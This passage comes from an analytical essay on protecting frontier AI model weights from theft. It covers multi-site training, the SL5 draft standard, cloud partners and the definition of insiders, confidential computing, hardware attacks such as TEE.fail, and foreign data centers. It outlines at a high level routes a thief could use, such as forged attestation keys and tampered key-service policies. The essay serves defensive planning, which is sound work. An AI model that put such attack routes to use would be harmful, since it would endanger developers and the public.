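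### Why every site still has a copy

Each site needs the weights to compute its own updates, so sending less data between sites does not reduce the number of copies. In Decoupled DiLoCo, every group of machines that trains independently has a full model, and the synchroniser holds the shared version, so a run with eight groups has nine live copies. Each group also saves its own checkpoints. A group that has been down for a long time fetches the current state from another group, so a full copy sometimes crosses the network during normal operation.

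The fragments that a group exchanges with the synchroniser are pieces of the weights themselves. Anyone who could read that connection for 24 steps would collect all 24, which together make a nearly current copy of the model. A developer can limit this exposure by giving each site its own part of the synchroniser, so only the differences have to travel between sites.

Low-communication training may even increase the number of copies of the weights. Douillard and colleagues tested scavenging, in which a training run adds spare machines as they become available. Their run began with four groups of machines and at times had 16, which cut the training time to 62 percent of what it would have been. Each added group needed a copy of the weights. Douillard presents the ability to use idle computing power anywhere as an advantage, and commercially it is, but it also means that an unfinished frontier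 model could spread to any site with spare chips.

With pipeline parallelism, which NVIDIA also considers suitable for long distances, no site needs a full copy of the weights. Each site can hold only some of the model's layers and pass intermediate results to the next. A thief would then have to steal from every site, not just the least secure one, to get the whole model. This works only if the developer also keeps the checkpoints divided, and the finished model must still be assembled somewhere before anyone can use it.

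### The SL5 draft's answer

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes how training might be protected against a state's top-priority operations. The draft, written by a nonprofit task force that consulted AI companies and security experts, places a developer's most sensitive work on a network with no outside connections. This network may cover several facilities joined by encrypted links.

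The weights are subject to stricter rules than the rest of the network. Only machines inside a "weight enclave" may use them, whether for training, inference or studying how the model works. Each enclave must be within a single facility. A developer may have several enclaves, but may not connect them directly by network.

Hardware at the enclave's boundary also limits how much data can leave per second. The developer sets this limit low enough that sending out a full copy of the weights would take impractically long. Unlike an alarm, the limit works even if nobody notices the theft. Data too large to send under the limit has to travel on encrypted physical media, such as a drive that a courier carries to the other site.

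Limiting how fast data can leave a site conflicts with training across sites. If the developer set the limit so that 2 TB would take a year to leave, or about 0.5 megabits per second, a single exchange of 4-bit differences would take three months. If the developer raised the limit until one exchange fitted into a day, a thief could remove the full weights in four days. Better compression would help, but the limit only works well when the weights are much larger than anything that legitimately has to leave. Thiergart and colleagues state this assumption and call for other controls where it does not hold.

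They acknowledge that training across sites "may prove infeasible" under the rule, or may need a very different approach from today's. Their one example of such an approach, which they call speculative, is reinforcement learning with a daily exchange of gradients on physical media. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts the weights based on how well it does.

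A courier could easily carry enough data, since one 2 TB drive delivered each day averages about 0.19 Gbps and he could carry several. The delay is the harder problem. With 10-second steps, each site would train alone for 8,640 steps between daily exchanges, compared with 24 in Google's tests and 512 in the momentum paper. Reinforcement learning may suit this better, because steps take longer when the model has to generate its attempts before each adjustment. If a step took 10 minutes, a day would contain 144 of them, which is within the range that researchers have tried in ordinary training. The proposal might therefore work, but it would need testing on large models before a developer could plan a data center around it.

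A secure enough network link would remove the need for couriers. For connections between facilities on the wider protected network, the draft requires at least two encryptors in series, from different suppliers. An encryptor sits at the edge of a site and makes outgoing data unreadable to anyone without the key. An attacker who knows a secret flaw in one encryptor still has to get past the other. Both must meet a US government standard for cryptographic equipment, and the draft suggests that the stronger devices available to government contractors may be preferable if a developer can get them.

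Thiergart and colleagues do not settle whether even this would protect a long-distance link from a state. They warn that if it would not, the rule on physical media could prohibit training across distant sites altogether. They ask for evidence, which they say may change the requirements.

Perfect encryptors would stop outsiders from reading the traffic, but an intruder who controlled a machine inside the enclave could still send the weights through them as easily as gradients. If the developer let enclaves exchange gradients over a fast link, it would need another way to ensure that only gradients went through and that the receiving enclave did not pass anything on.

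The draft also calls for guarded cabling wherever enclave traffic leaves the secure area, even if the traffic is encrypted. A company can do this between neighbouring buildings, but guarding 700 miles of fibre between Wisconsin and Atlanta would be much harder. The requirement therefore favours one very large campus over several linked ones.

### How much the links add to the danger

Training across sites is arguably a modest risk. Developers can encrypt the links, and a network like Microsoft's uses dedicated fibre instead of the public internet. A state that cannot easily break the encryption will probably attack the machines or staff at either end, as it would with a single site.

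Training sites are also few, and large companies with experienced security teams own most of them. In the earlier illustration, each site has an independent 2 percent chance of a breach per year, so going from one training site to two raises the yearly chance of at least one breach from 2 to about 4 percent. Epoch's hypothetical run over a dozen sites would raise it to about 22 percent, but a developer with two or three linked campuses is still far below that.

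Machines used only for training do not handle customer requests, so the developer can block far more of their connections than it could on machines that serve a chatbot.

Keeping training machines isolated takes continuing effort, however. Guo and Tomlinson note that the storage systems in an AI data center often bring in data from outside and may share models with external parties. Microsoft advertises that it can move different kinds of AI work between its linked sites to keep the chips busy. A campus used for training one month may serve customers the next, and operators have to close the connections again each time training resumes.

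Linked training sites are also not independent of each other, though the 2 percent illustration treats them as if they were. Google's system directs all the machines in a run with the same software, Pathways. An attacker who took over such software might reach the weights at every site at once, so linking sites can create a shared vulnerability as well as add another building to defend.

Adding a training campus increases the total risk only slightly if the developer will soon copy the weights to dozens of serving sites. It matters more if the developer keeps the model for its own staff, as Anthropic has done with Model 2, because the training sites may then hold a large share of all the copies.

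## Cloud partners and others with access to the hardware

Amazon owns the New Carlisle campus that Anthropic uses, and Microsoft owns the two Fairwater campuses that OpenAI uses. Many of the people who guard, repair and administer the machines at these sites do not work for the developer. Google, by contrast, runs its own models in its own data centers, but it also hosts Anthropic's models. A developer that rents machines has to trust the company that owns them, and usually several other companies with which it has no contract.

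### The layers beneath a rented accelerator

An accelerator is a chip built for the kind of arithmetic that AI models need. A developer that rents one can load its own software and weights onto it, but a good deal of other equipment and software lies underneath, and different people control each part. Arrangements vary, but a typical one looks like this, from the ground up:

| Layer | What it does | Who can usually reach it | What a thief could gain from it |
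|---|---|---|---|
| Building | Houses and guards the servers | Landlord, cloud company's technicians, repair contractors | Physical access to servers and drives |
| Power and cooling controls | Keep the servers running | Landlord, maintenance contractors | The ability to cause an outage, and perhaps a way into other networks at the site |
| Chips and firmware | Start and control each machine | Chip vendor and server maker, who write the firmware; cloud company, which installs it | Hidden code that runs beneath all other software |
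| Remote-management controller | A small separate computer in each server, for restarting or reinstalling it from afar | Cloud company's administrators | Control of the server without entering the building |
| Hypervisor | Divides one server into several virtual machines for customers | Cloud company's engineers | Ordinarily, the contents of the customers' memory |
| Cloud account system | Decides who may use which machines, files and keys | Developer's administrators, cloud company | Copies of stored files, new permissions, decryption keys |
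| Model software | Loads the weights and answers requests | Developer's engineers | The weights in readable form |

Someone who controls a lower layer can often get around the protections in the layers above it. For example, an intruder in the hypervisor doesn't need the passwords the developer set inside its virtual machine to read the memory that holds the weights.

A cloud company can forbid its staff to log in to customers' machines, but staff can still act on those machines through the "control plane". *Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025) describes this as a set of administrative tools that can shut down or duplicate customers' machines and change their configuration, including security settings.

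The layers also differ in how far a breach can spread. In the earlier formula, a bribed electrician who works for the landlord adds to p, the risk at one site. A stolen cloud account adds to c, the risk of a shared failure. A flaw in a chip vendor's firmware also adds to c, because it can affect that chip at every cloud company that uses it.

In February 2026, Anthropic listed several controls on its cloud accounts. Employees with special privileges have to log in again every hour. The system rejects sensitive operations from unapproved network locations, even if the credentials are valid, and it blocks attempts to write the weights to storage outside the protected area. These controls make a stolen password much less useful. But Anthropic relies on the cloud provider's own policy tools for at least some of them, so they probably offer little protection against someone who controls the provider's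 systems.

Anthropic also requires its partners to have security controls equivalent to its own, according to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). These include code review by several people, audit logs, penetration tests (simulated attacks by hired experts), protection against insiders, and approval before anyone gets access. Anthropic does not explain there how it checks that partners comply. It lists attacks on cloud providers among the threats it considered, but its examples of physical attacks are office break-ins and coercion of employees, not someone opening a server in a data center.

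### Contracts and copies

A large computing contract is weak evidence of where the weights are. Some of the machines it covers may not exist yet, and the developer may use the rest for small experiments or for preparing data. A running service is better evidence because it needs a copy of the weights, but a company that sells access to a model could be passing the requests on to machines somewhere else.

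| Developer | Host | Public evidence | Are weights there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amazon | Sells Opus 4.6 through Bedrock; Anthropic uses its New Carlisle campus | Very probably, at New Carlisle and elsewhere |
| Anthropic | Google | Sells Opus 4.6 through Vertex | Very probably, at unnamed sites |
| Anthropic | Microsoft | Sells Opus 4.6 through Azure, under an agreement from late 2025 | Probably, at unnamed sites |
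| OpenAI | Microsoft | OpenAI uses both Fairwater campuses | Very probably |
| OpenAI | Stargate campuses | Abilene is among the largest sites in operation; others are planned | Very probably at Abilene; not yet at sites that are only planned |

In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, Oliver Habryka notes that Amazon and Google each offer Claude in many regions and concludes that its weights are in a large number of their data centers. The inference is reasonable, but a cloud company can accept a request in one region and answer it from another, so a list of regions may overstate the number of sites.

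Habryka published the essay on the day Anthropic announced that Microsoft would become the third large cloud company to host Claude. He guessed, without much confidence, that Microsoft's data centers are substantially less secure than those of the other two. If he is right, the copies of Claude's weights at Microsoft may be the easiest to steal.

### Are a cloud company's staff insiders?

The essay's main claim was that Anthropic had probably broken its own security policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The policy's ASL-3 standard committed Anthropic to being highly protected against attackers including "corporate espionage teams". Habryka argued that this must cover espionage teams at Amazon, Google and Microsoft. He said an executive at one of these companies could give such a team practically unlimited physical access to the servers that run Claude, and a competent team could then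 extract the weights. He also thought it unlikely that Anthropic had cameras in the data centers or access logs it could trust.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that ASL-3 protections extend to all of the company's deployment environments, including the cloud, but said he could not discuss specific partnerships. Habryka then asked whether this meant that no cloud provider could extract the weights, even with an executive's support. By Habryka's account, Clinton answered that a May 2025 update to the policy, which excluded "sophisticated insiders", addressed the concern.

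Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, agreed that the attack was outside the policy's scope. He also doubted that these companies had teams for stealing from their partners, or that executives would approve such a theft at current levels of AI capability. The two replies are compatible, since Anthropic could apply the same standard, with the same people excluded from it, in every building. But whether the exclusion covers an Amazon executive depends on what "insider" means.

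Habryka took "insiders" to mean people who work for Anthropic, and reported that everyone he had asked read it the same way. Karnofsky thought the term could naturally include people at partner companies, and cited a definition from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. He also noted that RAND's report gives company employees as an example of insiders, which suggests there are other kinds, but he conceded that nearly all of the report's discussion of insiders concerns employees.

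The policy's wording favours Habryka's position. In the version that Anthropic reprinted in May 2025, the exclusion of sophisticated insiders appears in a footnote to the words "internal employees". An Amazon executive has access to the relevant machines but is not an internal employee of Anthropic.

Karnofsky later said he had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights. On this view, Anthropic does aim to stop partners' employees who have physical access to the machines but no permission to use the weights. Karnofsky's impression was that Anthropic is highly protected against them, though he said he did not know all the details and the judgement was not his to make. Habryka still doubted this. By then, they disagreed more about whether someone with physical access to a server can extract the weights than about terminology.

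The definition also affects how many people the policy leaves out. Habryka estimated that Karnofsky's original reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, compared with the 50 to 100 that he and others had assumed. Karnofsky did not think thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access, and expected Anthropic's own employees to outnumber them. Suppose, for illustration, that each such person independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of agreeing to help a thief. The chance that at least one agrees in a given year is then 0.7 percent with 75 people and 22 percent with 2,500. Someone who agrees might still fail, but the larger group gives a state many more people to try to recruit.

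Habryka guessed that there was about a 6 percent chance that one of the three companies would think such a theft worth attempting within a year. That seems high for companies that would risk criminal charges and the trust of all their cloud customers. But a state would not need an executive's approval if it could recruit a technician or an administrator. The policy excludes states that specifically target Anthropic under either reading, so the argument over wording changes little about what Anthropic promises against them. Physical access still matters a great deal, because a state's recruit could use the same access as a corporate espionage team.

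Habryka suggested that Anthropic write an explicit exception for large computing providers into its policy, replace the word "insider", or at least define it. Anthropic did none of these in the February 2026 Risk Report. It still counted corporate espionage among the threats it defends against, but did not specify whether a partner's staff can be insiders. This ambiguity matters in practice because, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic still commits to at least ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological weapons thresholds, whatever its competitors do.

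A clear definition would establish what Anthropic has promised. Checking whether it keeps the promise would require an independent firm to try to extract the weights from a server of the kind that runs Claude, with full physical access and help from the cloud company's staff, and to publish whether it succeeded. It would also help to know how many people at each partner can reach such servers, physically or remotely, and who controls the decryption keys. Anthropic could publish these facts without revealing how the defences work. Certifications such as ISO 27001, which Anthropic holds, are less informative because they mostly assess how an organisation manages security, not whether a particular attack would succeed.

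### How confidential computing works

The best technical answer to an untrusted host is confidential computing, which uses hardware to keep data isolated from the machine's operator while a program works on it. Some such isolation is necessary because a model cannot run at useful speed on encrypted weights. Methods for computing directly on encrypted numbers exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider them too immature for large models. The weights therefore have to be readable somewhere, and confidential computing tries to confine that to a protected area inside the chips. In outline, the process works like this:

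1. **Encryption.** The developer encrypts the weights before it stores them with the cloud company. A separate key service holds the key.
2. **Measured start-up.** As the server starts, security hardware computes a hash of each piece of software that it loads, up to and including the program that will run the model. A hash is a short number that works like a fingerprint. If anyone changes the software, the hash changes too.
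3. **Remote attestation.** The hardware puts the hashes into a document and signs it with a secret key of its own. The document also contains a temporary public key from the program, which anyone can use to encrypt a message that only that program can read.
4. **Key release.** The key service checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the approved software. If they match, it encrypts the key to the weights with the program's temporary key and sends it over.
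5. **Protected memory.** The program decrypts the weights inside its protected area. The hardware keeps the operating system, the hypervisor and debugging tools out of that area, and typically encrypts its contents in memory.

The last step is more complicated because the accelerator is separate from the server's main processor (the CPU), and the weights have to travel between them. Some accelerators, such as NVIDIA's H100, have their own protections and can receive the weights in encrypted form. With other accelerators, the system has to extend the CPU's protected area to include them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this is less secure because the weights then cross the connection unencrypted.

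If all of this works, most of the people in the table of layers lose their access to the weights. An administrator who controls the hypervisor sees only encrypted memory, and a thief who copies the stored file cannot read it. A technician who loads altered software gets no decryption key, because the hashes do not match. The cloud company could not read the data on the machines, though it could still switch them off.

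An attacker would then turn to the key service. The easiest arrangement is to use the cloud company's own service, which can already check attestation documents. In an example from Pattern Labs and Anthropic, a thief takes over the developer's administrator account, finds the encrypted weights, changes the key service's policy so that it accepts his own request, and decrypts the weights without attacking the protected hardware.

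A developer can avoid this by running the key service on its own machines, but it has to build a secure service itself and protect the connection to the cloud. It can also run the service inside the protected area, so the key never leaves. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND as effectively requiring this at SL4 and SL5. They also suggest keeping the key service offline for especially dangerous models, except when a server needs to load the weights.

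The program that handles the decrypted weights also has to be trustworthy. Attestation shows that the approved program is running, but the hardware won't stop that program from leaking the weights if it has a flaw. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend letting everyone involved inspect the source code. They also recommend a reproducible build, in which several parties build the program from the same code and check that the results are identical. Without this check, an intruder on the machine that builds the program could insert malicious code into the one place where the weights are readable.

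Confidential computing during inference does not protect copies of the weights made earlier. If the developer trains the model on ordinary machines, an unencrypted copy exists before inference begins. The developer has to destroy that copy or avoid creating it by training inside protected hardware as well.

It is unclear how widely confidential computing is used to protect frontier models today. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell some form of it. When Anthropic announced its work with Pattern Labs, it said it was "researching and building" such technology. Anthropic's February 2026 list of ten notable security controls does not include confidential computing, but the list was not meant to be complete, so the omission is only weak evidence that Anthropic was not yet using it widely.

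*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 experts from industry, government and research to rank the most important areas for improving AI security. Confidential computing came fourth, and a tamper-proof hardware module for storing weights came eighth. Gekker works for Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), and the paper discloses that the company could profit from several of the recommendations. Irregular sells security assessments and red-teaming, so the two hardware items are not the most obvious conflict of interest.

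### Attacks on the hardware itself

Companies that sell confidential computing hardware generally do not promise that it will withstand physical attacks. In the draft SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues list this as one of the gaps between current products and what protection against a state would need. The vendors' position is understandable for ordinary customers, who worry mainly about hackers and other tenants of the same cloud, but it is a serious limitation for model weights because a state can recruit a technician who has physical access to the server.

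In 2025, a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that exploits this gap by observing the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. According to The Hacker News (2025), the equipment cost less than $1,000, and the attack extracted secret keys from the latest protected environments of both Intel and AMD. In some cases these included attestation keys from fully updated machines that Intel or AMD still classed as trusted.

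Earlier estimates put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. The new figure is within the budget of RAND's weakest category of attacker, the lone amateur, so access to the server is now the main obstacle.

An attestation key is more valuable to a thief than the contents of one server's memory, because whoever has it can sign a document certifying that an unprotected machine is a protected one. A key service that accepts the document will send the key that decrypts the weights to a machine the thief controls. If the key service accepts any genuine machine of the right type, the thief may not need to extract the attestation key from the developer's own servers. The developer could reduce this risk by accepting only machines it has registered individually, but it would then have to trust whoever looks after those machines.

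The researchers also used the extracted keys to attack NVIDIA's confidential computing, and could run AI workloads without the protections that attestation was supposed to guarantee. The attack worked because NVIDIA's system relies on the CPU's protected environment. Thiergart and colleagues describe the same dependence in Blackwell, a recent generation of NVIDIA accelerators, where isolating memory and checking code both depend on the CPU. A developer that buys Blackwell accelerators therefore also relies on the security of an Intel or AMD processor.

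Two related attacks from 2025, Battering RAM and WireTap, also captured valuable data with a device placed between the processor and memory. SecurityWeek reported that they worked only on DDR4, an older type of memory, while TEE.fail works on DDR5, which the newest servers use. Buying newer machines therefore protected against this kind of attack only briefly.

Intel and AMD both published advisories about TEE.fail, but according to SC Media, neither intends to issue a fix. A software update would probably not be enough, because the weakness lies partly in how the chips encrypt memory. The same data at the same location always produces the same encrypted result, so an observer can tell when data there repeats.

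The researchers did not steal a frontier model's weights in any of these experiments, and they had a server to themselves. A thief in a data center would have to get past guards and cameras and tamper with a machine that others are monitoring. Confidential computing also still stops a hacker who breaks into the hypervisor from abroad, and there are far more such hackers than people who can open the server. But the experiments support Habryka's position on physical access. If Anthropic's partners rely on standard Intel or AMD protection, a skilled team with free access to the hardware could probably defeat it.

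Thiergart and colleagues call for accelerators that control access to their own memory without relying on the CPU, encrypt the data they exchange with each other, and resist physical tampering. They cite Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that does not require trusting the CPU. They also want protection against intruders who combine several permitted operations to leak the weights. Such features take years to develop, so AI developers have to request them while vendors are still designing the chips.

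### The case for partners

Anthropic could avoid depending on cloud companies by owning all its data centers, but it would then have to secure them itself. In May 2025, 5.2 percent of its employees worked on security or closely related tasks. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have run large data centers for many years, and each can spread the cost of guards, monitoring and specialised hardware over many customers. A young company that built its first campus in a hurry would probably make mistakes that these companies made and corrected long ago.

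Amazon's Nitro System is a good example of the protection an experienced partner can offer. Amazon runs customers' virtual machines on this custom hardware and software, which it designed so that none of its own operators can access customers' data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that Amazon's terms of service include this guarantee and that a third party has verified it. This is decent evidence that an Amazon administrator could not log in and copy Claude's weights. It is weaker evidence that a team could not copy them if it had its managers' support and could open the servers, and it applies only to Amazon.

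Owning the buildings would also leave several of the other risks in place. The developer would still buy chips and firmware from the same vendors and need contractors for power and cooling. It would also have to hire technicians, whom a state could try to recruit as easily as Amazon's. The developer would gain the right to choose and monitor these people itself, which would help more if it had a capable security department.

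A partnership can make theft harder if neither company can get at the weights alone. Suppose a state has a 2 percent chance per year of compromising the developer and, independently, a 2 percent chance of compromising the cloud company. If breaching either one is enough to steal the weights, the chance of theft is about 4 percent. If the cloud company holds only encrypted weights and the developer holds the key but cannot reach the machines, the thief has to breach both, and the chance falls to 0.04 percent. Confidential computing would make the second arrangement possible. With present hardware, however, a recruit who can open the cloud company's servers may be able to get the weights without breaching the developer's key service, which would put the risk closer to 4 percent.

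## Data centers in other countries

If a technician steals a model's weights from a data center in Abu Dhabi, the developer has to rely on the police of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) to investigate, instead of the American police who would handle a theft in the United States. The technician may also be working for the UAE government.

American developers are looking abroad for data center sites, partly because power and permits are hard to get at home. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the think tank IAPS that drew on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security, predicts that companies will build many AI data centers outside the West for such reasons, and that those sites will be "especially vulnerable to attacks".

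### What a host government can do

A government can send police into a data center on its territory, order the operator to hand over equipment, or pressure an employee who lives there. It may also be able to forbid the operator from telling the developer. Countries differ in how much of this needs a judge's approval, but a contract between the developer and the operator cannot override these powers.

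The UAE's government might not need to give such an order. Its national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, controls G42, the AI company that leads the country's largest project, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). G42 pays for the buildings, while OpenAI and the American software company Oracle are to operate the data center, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center*. This should keep G42's staff out of the software. It is less clear whether it would also keep them away from the servers, and the TEE.fail experiments suggest that someone with unrestricted access to a server can defeat current confidential computing.

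The UAE also has a lot to lose by stealing weights, because the United States could cut off its supply of chips if it found out. Reuters reported that the UAE obtained access to Nvidia's chips by agreeing to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in American data centers.

The risk from a host country depends mostly on whether it wants to steal the weights. Suppose, as an illustration, that a host would succeed nine times in ten if it tried, but has only a 1 percent chance of trying in a given year. The yearly risk from the host is then 0.9 percent. If other states have a 2 percent chance of stealing the weights from the same site that year, the total risk is 1 − 0.991 × 0.98, or 2.9 percent. If relations with the United States break down and the host's chance of trying rises to 20 percent, the total becomes 1 − 0.82 × 0.98, or 19.6 percent, even though the site's security is the same.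 Alliances can change much faster than a developer can move a data center.

A host country with no interest in the weights may still be a convenient place for another state to steal them. A Chinese or Russian intelligence officer trying to recruit a technician there has to avoid the local security service instead of the FBI, and that service may have other priorities and may not tell the developer what it finds. A capable and intrusive local service would make the officer's work harder, but it would also make the host country more dangerous if that country decided to steal the weights itself.

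A foreign site's equipment also passes through local ports, customs offices and contractors, which gives more people physical access to it. IAPS warns that attackers can tamper with cables, cooling or power systems before installation. Construction is another opportunity for tampering. More than 5,000 people were working on the first phase in Abu Dhabi in December 2025, according to The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025). A developer can send its own inspectors to look for hidden devices, but the host government can deny them visas.

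### Vetting staff who are not American

The draft SL5 standard sorts employees into five levels by how much access they have. Only people at the top level may enter areas with protected weights unescorted, and they must be accompanied by a second cleared person. Vetting for the top two levels includes interviews with candidates and people who know them. Thiergart and colleagues call the scheme the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearance, but they do not know whether it is strong enough for SL5.

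They also list as an open question how to screen non-US citizens and staff in international offices to an equivalent standard. This is difficult in the Gulf, for example, where many workers come from third countries. An American company may be unable to check a candidate's police record or past employers without help from the government that holds the records. If the company asks the host government to vet staff, it gives a possible attacker influence over who guards the weights.

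Sending Americans would solve part of this, but the developer would need to find enough who are willing to move, and they would be subject to local law and pressure once there. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that the US government might have to get involved, for instance through classified contracts or by sharing information about candidates. Government involvement would help less with local staff, since US security clearances normally go only to US citizens.

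The two-person rule is also weaker against a host government. Suppose a site has 100 cleared employees and a foreign spy has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of recruiting each of them in a year. The spy has a 9.5 percent chance of recruiting at least one employee, but only a one in a million chance of recruiting both members of a particular pair. If the host government does the recruiting, the chances are not independent, because it can give both members the same order.

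### The Abu Dhabi campus and other sites

In May 2025, the UAE and the United States announced a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 GW. Its first part is Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster that will cost $30 billion, according to Reuters. The table compares it with other projects. The last three rows are based on the companies' 2025 announcements, and the plans may have changed since.

| Site | Planned capacity | Companies | Stage | Stated use |
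|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | 1 GW, of which 200 MW comes first | G42 builds; OpenAI and Oracle to operate | First 200 MW expected in 2026 | Advanced models for the UAE's agencies and companies |
| Rest of the Abu Dhabi campus | 4 GW | G42, with tenants to be settled | Under revision | Depends on the tenants |
| Humain and xAI, Saudi Arabia | 500 MW | Humain, which the Saudi sovereign wealth fund owns, and xAI | Announced November 2025 | Computing for xAI, alongside a plan to offer its Grok models nationwide |
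| Stargate Norway, near Narvik | 230 MW | Nscale and Aker | Announced July 2025 | Computing for OpenAI and others |
| Visakhapatnam, India | About 1 GW | Google, with Indian partners | Announced October 2025 | Google's AI and cloud services |

The uses in the last column do not determine where the weights will be stored. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said Stargate UAE would have enough capacity to connect every government agency and commercial institution in the country to the world's most advanced models. If those models run on the site's machines, their weights must be there too. But OpenAI could also send the requests to data centers in the United States and use the machines in Abu Dhabi for less sensitive work.

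OpenAI's frontier weights are probably not at the campus yet. An executive had promised the first 200 megawatts by the third quarter of 2026, but on October 26 EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* still said they were expected to operate in 2026. OpenAI was supposed to take roughly 1 GW, about a fifth of the campus. It had not signed a lease by mid-September, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Fakti.bg's *OpenAI freezes mega-deal for Abu Dhabi data center*. OpenAI told Reuters that month that it was making "good progress".

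OpenAI has also made new agreements with Abu Dhabi's government, energy companies and state investors, as Lee (2026) described in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*. Funds in the region are reportedly discussing a share in an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. As an investor, the UAE would have a reason to guard OpenAI's weights, because it would lose money if someone stole them, but it would also have more influence over the company.

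Other developers may also use the Stargate UAE campus. In October 2025, G42 was in advanced talks about it with companies including Google and Microsoft, according to Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025). If several of them ran their best models there, the UAE government would have physical access to the weights of competing developers.

### Drone strikes and theft

On March 1, 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the UAE, and another exploded near a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, which studies data center reliability, called the strikes the first confirmed military attacks on a large cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

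Amazon divides each cloud region into availability zones, which are separate groups of data centers with their own power and cooling, so that the others can take over if one fails. The strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE region at once. Sites in both countries were still offline in September, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that some customers had permanently lost data.

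These reports concern the destruction of data centers rather than the theft of weights. A drone that destroys a server also destroys the copy of the weights on it, but the developer has other copies. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it chose the Bahrain site because it hosted US military work, and Amazon declined to comment on the claim. Hosting military work is a reason to disable the site, which does not require reading any data stored there.

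A missile strike on a data center can make it easier to steal model weights afterwards. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) notes that Amazon uses guards, fences, cameras and alarms to keep intruders out. A missile can disable all of these. Firefighters and repair crews then have to enter, and someone has to account for every damaged drive. After the strikes, Amazon also told its customers to move their data to other regions. A developer moving its weights in a hurry could easily leave a copy somewhere it had not planned to. Encrypting stored weights and keeping the key in another country would remove much of this danger.

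In April, Iran's armed forces threatened Stargate UAE in a video that showed its location on a map. The location was not publicly known, but two people familiar with the matter confirmed to Reuters that it was correct. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. The map shows that a hostile state was studying the site before it opened. It does not prove that Iran had a source inside the project, because a large construction site is hard to hide from satellites.

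The UAE is revising its plans. Four of Reuters' sources said the 5 GW would probably be spread over a network of data centers across the country instead of one campus. Officials are also considering air defences, blast-resistant concrete, underground halls, and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data. G42 said work on the campus was progressing as planned.

Spreading a service across several sites protects it against drones but gives thieves more places to steal the weights. At the earlier illustrative risk of 2 percent per site, the chance of at least one breach a year would be 18 percent if ten sites held the weights. The host government's chance of stealing them hardly changes, since it controls the territory under all ten. A developer could limit the damage by keeping its best models at only one or two sites, and a hall inside a mountain with a single entrance might protect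 against both drones and thieves.

### What US rules require

The US government controls exports of advanced chips to limit who can build large AI systems. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration extended these controls to model weights in its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The framework created a legal category, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). A closed model is one whose developer does not publish the weights.

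The framework sorted countries into three groups for access to chips. Eighteen close allies had preferential access, countries under arms embargoes had almost none, and the rest, including the Gulf states, faced caps on the computing power they could import. Companies that met security conditions could get approval to build beyond the caps. The White House said at the time that the framework also set security standards for weights so that developers could store and use them abroad.

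The Trump administration withdrew the framework in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect, and did not replace it. Its later deal with the UAE was about access to chips. The administration gave the UAE the same access as European countries, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted by forum user BenLurkin (2026) in *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone*.

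The Commerce Department kept its underlying legal powers, however, and on June 12, 2026, it ordered Anthropic to get a licence before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The order covered foreign people anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) reported that the order's stated reason was that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models.

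Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. On June 26, the department exempted a list of trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Four days later it dropped the requirement for both models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

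The order was mainly about people using the models from afar. It is unsettled whether a company exports anything when it answers a prompt from abroad, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog. Copying the weights to a server in another country is much more clearly an export. Yet since the framework was withdrawn, the US has apparently had no general rule on where developers may keep closed weights. The government may have attached conditions on weights to individual chip licences, but otherwise it would have to send another letter like the one in June to restrict where they are kept.

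Such a letter would work less well if the weights were already abroad. Anthropic could switch off Mythos and Fable in June because it still controlled access to them. If a copy were in a foreign data center, the company would need the operator to obey the order, and the host government could tell the operator not to.

### The case for building there

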